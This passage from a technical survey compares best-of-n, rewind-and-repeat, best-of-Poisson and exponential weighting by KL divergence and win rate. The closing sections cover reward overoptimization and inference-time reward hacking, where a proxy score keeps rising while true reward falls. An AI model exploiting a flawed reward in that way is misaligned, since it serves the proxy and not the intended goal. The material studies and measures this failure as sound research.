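Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, the procedure described earlier that keeps drawing until a response reaches a reward threshold.

Suppose a share p of base responses reaches the threshold. The procedure returns only these responses, each with 1/p times its base probability. The log ratio is therefore always log(1/p), and so is the KL divergence. A fresh base response misses the threshold with probability 1−p and loses. Otherwise, both responses come from the same distribution, and each wins half the time. The procedure's win rate is therefore 1 − p + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

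A win rate of 0.8 requires p = 0.4, which gives a KL divergence of log 2.5 = 0.916 nats. This is higher than for best-of-4 because the procedure raises the probability of every acceptable response by the same factor, whether the response is just above the threshold or the best. At high win rates the difference in KL divergence approaches 1 − log 2, or 0.307 nats.

The procedure needs fewer draws than best-of-n, though. It matches the win rate of best-of-n with (n+1)/2 draws on average, so reaching 0.8 takes 2.5 draws instead of 4. Beirami and colleagues conclude that it raises the reward more for a given amount of computation, while best-of-n gives the better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. They leave open how to get the best win rate, KL divergence and computation together.

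The expressions for this procedure hold for every model, with or without ties. Its KL divergence, log(1/p), is also easy to estimate. If the first acceptable response is draw number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) has an expected value of exactly log(1/p). A run that succeeds on the first draw contributes 0, and a run that succeeds on the third contributes 1.5.

A single threshold for all prompts makes the trade-off worse. Suppose 10% of base responses reach the threshold on half of the prompts and 70% reach it on the other half. The average win rate is still 0.8, but the average KL divergence rises from 0.916 to 1.330 nats. Best-of-n avoids this because in the idealised model it has the same KL divergence on every prompt.

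### Best-of-Poisson

The exponential policy is hard to sample from because generating its next token requires the total weight of all possible continuations of the text. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes best-of-Poisson as a practical substitute. This method draws a random number N from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and then runs best-of-(N+1).

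Given N, the factor at quantile u is (N+1)·u^N. Averaging it over the Poisson distribution gives

f(u) = (μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1)),

which is an exponential curve multiplied by a slowly rising line. The win rate is 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ². For a win rate of 0.8, μ is 3.67 and the KL divergence is 0.618 nats, less than 0.001 above the minimum.

The table compares all four methods at a win rate of 0.8.

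| Method | KL divergence in nats | Factor for the worst responses | Factor for the best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting, c = 4.80 | 0.617 | 0.04 | 4.84 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3.67 | 0.618 | 0.03 | 4.67 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 0 | 4 |
| Resampling until a threshold, p = 0.4 | 0.916 | 0 | 2.5 |

For the last three methods, the factor for the best responses is also the average number of draws, because each method returns the very best response whenever it draws it. Best-of-Poisson gets closer to the optimum than best-of-4 because it sometimes makes only one draw (in 2.5% of runs here), which leaves the worst responses a little probability, as exponential weighting does.

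Khalaf and colleagues evaluated the excess numerically for all μ and found that it is at most 0.007 nats when both policies have the same average reward. They assume uniformly distributed rewards, so the average reward equals the win rate. The excess of best-of-n over the optimum is also small, peaking at about 0.024 nats near a win rate of 0.73.

### A conjecture about best-of-n from real models

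For real models both the KL divergence and the win rate fall below their standard expressions, so the point for a given n moves left and down from the curve. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that, for any base policy, best-of-n never has a higher win rate than the curve gives at its actual KL divergence.

They prove a weaker result. They combine their error bounds into a lower curve that best-of-n can't fall below and an upper curve that it can't exceed. With a collision probability of 0.001 and n = 4, the lower curve passes through a win rate of 0.7985 at 0.636 nats, and the upper curve passes through 0.8 at 0.612 nats.

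The conjecture is false as stated, but by a small margin. One counterexample, which is not from the paper, is a model with five responses, where the worst has probability 1/3 and the other four have probability 1/6 each. Best-of-2 returns them, from worst to best, with probabilities 4/36, 5/36, 7/36, 9/36 and 11/36. The KL divergence is 0.1692 nats and the win rate is 284/432, or 0.6574, while the curve gives 0.6556 at that divergence. If the four better responses are replaced by very many rare ones with the same total probability, the win rate is 0.6605, while the curve gives 0.6568 at the corresponding divergence.

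The common bad response helps because idealised best-of-n pushes the probability of the very worst responses towards zero, which increases the KL divergence by more than the gain in win rate justifies. When a single common response fills the bottom of the scale, best-of-n multiplies the probability of that whole range by one moderate factor, which is closer to exponential weighting.

The violation can't be large, because no policy exceeds the exponential policy's curve, which is less than one percentage point above the best-of-n curve everywhere.

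A common best response has the opposite effect, lowering the win rate for a given KL divergence. With two equally likely responses, best-of-n approaches a win rate of 0.75 and a KL divergence of 0.693 nats as n grows, while the curve gives a win rate of 0.812 at that KL divergence. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the base probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best, and best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.717 at 0.445 nats. The smallest KL divergence any policy can have at that win rate is 0.413 nats, and the curve gives 0.323. Most of the extra KL divergence relative to the curve comes from the model having only three responses, not from the choice of best-of-n.

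### How close to optimal is best-of-n?

Gui and colleagues call best-of-n "essentially optimal" in the tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence. At n = 2, the exponential policy with the same KL divergence wins 67.6% of comparisons, against 66.7% for best-of-2. The difference shrinks to 0.4 percentage points at n = 4 and 0.08 at n = 8. The result holds when rewards are continuous and no two responses have the same reward.

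How close best-of-n comes to the best policy with the same KL divergence also depends on whether success is measured by win rate or average reward. For average reward, the gap depends on the reward distribution. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-4 raises the average by 1.03 standard deviations, while the best policy raises it by 1.13. If the reward instead has a long exponential tail at the top, the gains are 1.08 and 1.59. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it favours the top response equally whether it is far better than the rest or only slightly better.

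*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* settles when best-of-n is exactly optimal for average reward. Its authors, Balasundaram and Rameshwar, consider a single output with distinct rewards and compare best-of-n with KL-constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that the two policies coincide if and only if the reward r has the distribution function

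P(r ≤ l) = e^(β(l−b)/(n−1)) for l ≤ b, and 1 above b.

Here b is the highest possible reward, and β is the strength of the reinforcement learning solution, which multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to e^(βr). The condition therefore requires b − r to follow an exponential distribution. It comes from setting e^(βr) equal to u^(n−1), up to a constant factor, which makes r a constant plus a multiple of the log of the quantile u. *BOND* found best-of-n to be the exact solution for this same reward. If a reward meets the condition for one n, it meets it for every n, with β proportional to n−1.

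Best-of-n is thus exactly optimal for the average log quantile and nearly optimal for the win rate, which is the average quantile. A real reward function may not be distributed like its log quantile, but if its values are distinct, replacing it with its log quantile doesn't change which sample best-of-n selects.

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang and colleagues assume that the model draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of separate token scores. They set n = e^(mδ), where δ is the allowed KL divergence per token. As responses get longer, the per-token KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning tends to zero.

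The proof has two parts. The first shows that with this n, the token frequencies in the selected response approach those of the optimal policy, so the two average rewards per token converge. The second shows that if a policy stays within the KL limit and its reward is within ε of the optimal reward, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most α·ε, where α is the strength of the optimal policy's weighting.

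Under these assumptions, the optimal policy still draws its tokens independently, but best-of-n makes them dependent. In an example with two tokens and n = 2, best-of-n chooses the highest-scoring token with probability 0.334 at each position. It chooses that token at both positions with probability 0.078, compared with 0.112 if the choices were independent.

The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. Language models choose each token based on the previous ones, and reward models usually score a response as a whole. The required n also grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 samples. Because the theorem concerns divergence per token, the total divergence between the two policies may still grow with length, though more slowly than m.

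Numerical checks by Yang and colleagues are more relevant to ordinary values of n. They drew base policies and rewards at random and compared the two methods at the same KL limit. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two policies was at most 0.01 nats for n from 1 to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Results for one kind of random reward don't prove much about learned rewards, since the examples with normal and long-tailed rewards show that the form of the reward matters.

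*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar) extends the asymptotic result from independent tokens to Markov models, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The model must be able to move between all contexts and start from its long-run distribution. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, each depending on two neighbouring contexts. With n = e^(mδ), which is still exponential in m, the divergence per token again tends to zero.

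### What the standard formula does to published comparisons

Published plots of reward or win rate against KL divergence often use the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, which places best-of-n too far to the right. Beirami and colleagues point out that the true curve is at least as good as the published one. If a published comparison shows best-of-n ahead, this error can't be the reason.

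This argument requires a measured reward or win rate. If a plot also uses n/(n+1) for the win rate, both coordinates are too high, and the plot may make best-of-n look better than it is, as it would for the two-response model.

Researchers estimate the KL divergence of competing trained models by sampling, and these estimates can be too high or too low. A comparison with best-of-n therefore uses an upper bound for best-of-n and a noisy estimate for the trained model.

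Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used a KL penalty only in their experiments on the penalty itself, and their main text doesn't say how they estimated PPO's KL divergence. They ran best-of-n with n up to 60,000, which is 10.0 nats by the formula. The comparison favoured best-of-n, which reached its best quality at a much lower KL divergence than PPO did.

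The error in the formula probably matters little here. The prompts were a broad range of natural-language instructions, many of which call for long answers, and the rewards were finely graded scores from learned models. Some prompts may have had short answers. Suppose 5% of all the prompts had a best answer with a probability of at least 0.5. The KL divergence on those prompts could not exceed 0.693 nats, so at n = 60,000 the average would be at most 9.54 nats instead of 10.0. Gao and colleagues use the square root of the KL divergence in their fits, and this would fall from 3.16 to 3.09. The change would alter their fitted constants slightly and increase the advantage of best-of-n over PPO.

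Beirami and colleagues also list *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal and colleagues, 2023), which covers blockwise selection, among the papers whose curves rely on the formula. One illustration in that paper has four candidates per block, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 0.636 nats per block.

In such a comparison, the error for ordinary best-of-n again depends on response length and on how finely the reward grades responses. For blockwise selection, the upper bound is especially loose when blocks are short, so a curve based on it would make the method look much worse than it is. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* also notes that blockwise selection isn't designed to solve PPO's KL-penalised objective optimally.

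Correcting the formula matters most for benchmarks with short answers or pass/fail rewards. For the earlier checker that passes half of a model's solutions, a plot based on the formula would put best-of-16 at 1.835 nats instead of the true 0.693. Another method with the same pass rate and an estimated divergence of 1.2 nats would look better than best-of-16 on that plot, although it is worse.

### Equal KL divergence, different quality

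All the curves so far assume that the same reward selects the responses and decides the comparisons. If a different judge decides the comparisons, the KL divergence determines only the range of possible win rates. At 0.636 nats, the win rate can be anywhere from 80.4%, for the best possible policy, down to 19.6%, for a policy that favours bad responses just as strongly.

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the policy scored higher under the small reward model at a given KL divergence, but its judged quality didn't measurably improve. The extra score came from responses that the small model overrated. The researchers caution that this result may depend on the training settings. They also compared PPO and best-of-n at equal scores under the small reward model instead of equal KL divergence, and the methods looked much more alike. PPO started with a larger gap between the small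 model's score and the judged quality, but it peaked at a higher judged quality than best-of-n.

Methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plots win rates judged by GPT-4 against the KL divergence from the starting model. A correction that discouraged long answers changed the win rate at a given KL divergence, but quality still fell at high divergence. These win rates are measured against human-written answers from the dataset, so n/(n+1) is not an upper limit on them.

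The amount of preference data also limits how much a given KL divergence can improve performance. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), true performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The study used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and trained reward models on weaker models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law fitted the results closely for both best-of-n and exponential weighting, with R² between 97% and 99%. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, it reaches log M when n is about 2.7·M, or about 2,700 samples for 1,000 comparisons. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the law leaves out constant factors.

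Khalaf and colleagues measured the decline directly. They took 12,600 responses per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and trained small reward models on preferences from a larger reward model. In some runs the true reward rose with n and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. They propose using a sample of responses with both scores to find the n or μ at which the true reward peaks, which requires access to the true reward, or a good substitute, at least once.

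They also state a theorem that the true reward under best-of-n either changes in one direction only or has a single turning point. The theorem is too broad because it covers every bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses in the top 0.1% by the selection reward or between the 70th and 95th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is 0.25 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 8, 0.10 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 5,000. It rises, falls and rises again, while the KL divergence grows steadily. A developer who stops increasing n at the first peak may therefore miss a higher reward, and testing only large n may miss the decline in between.
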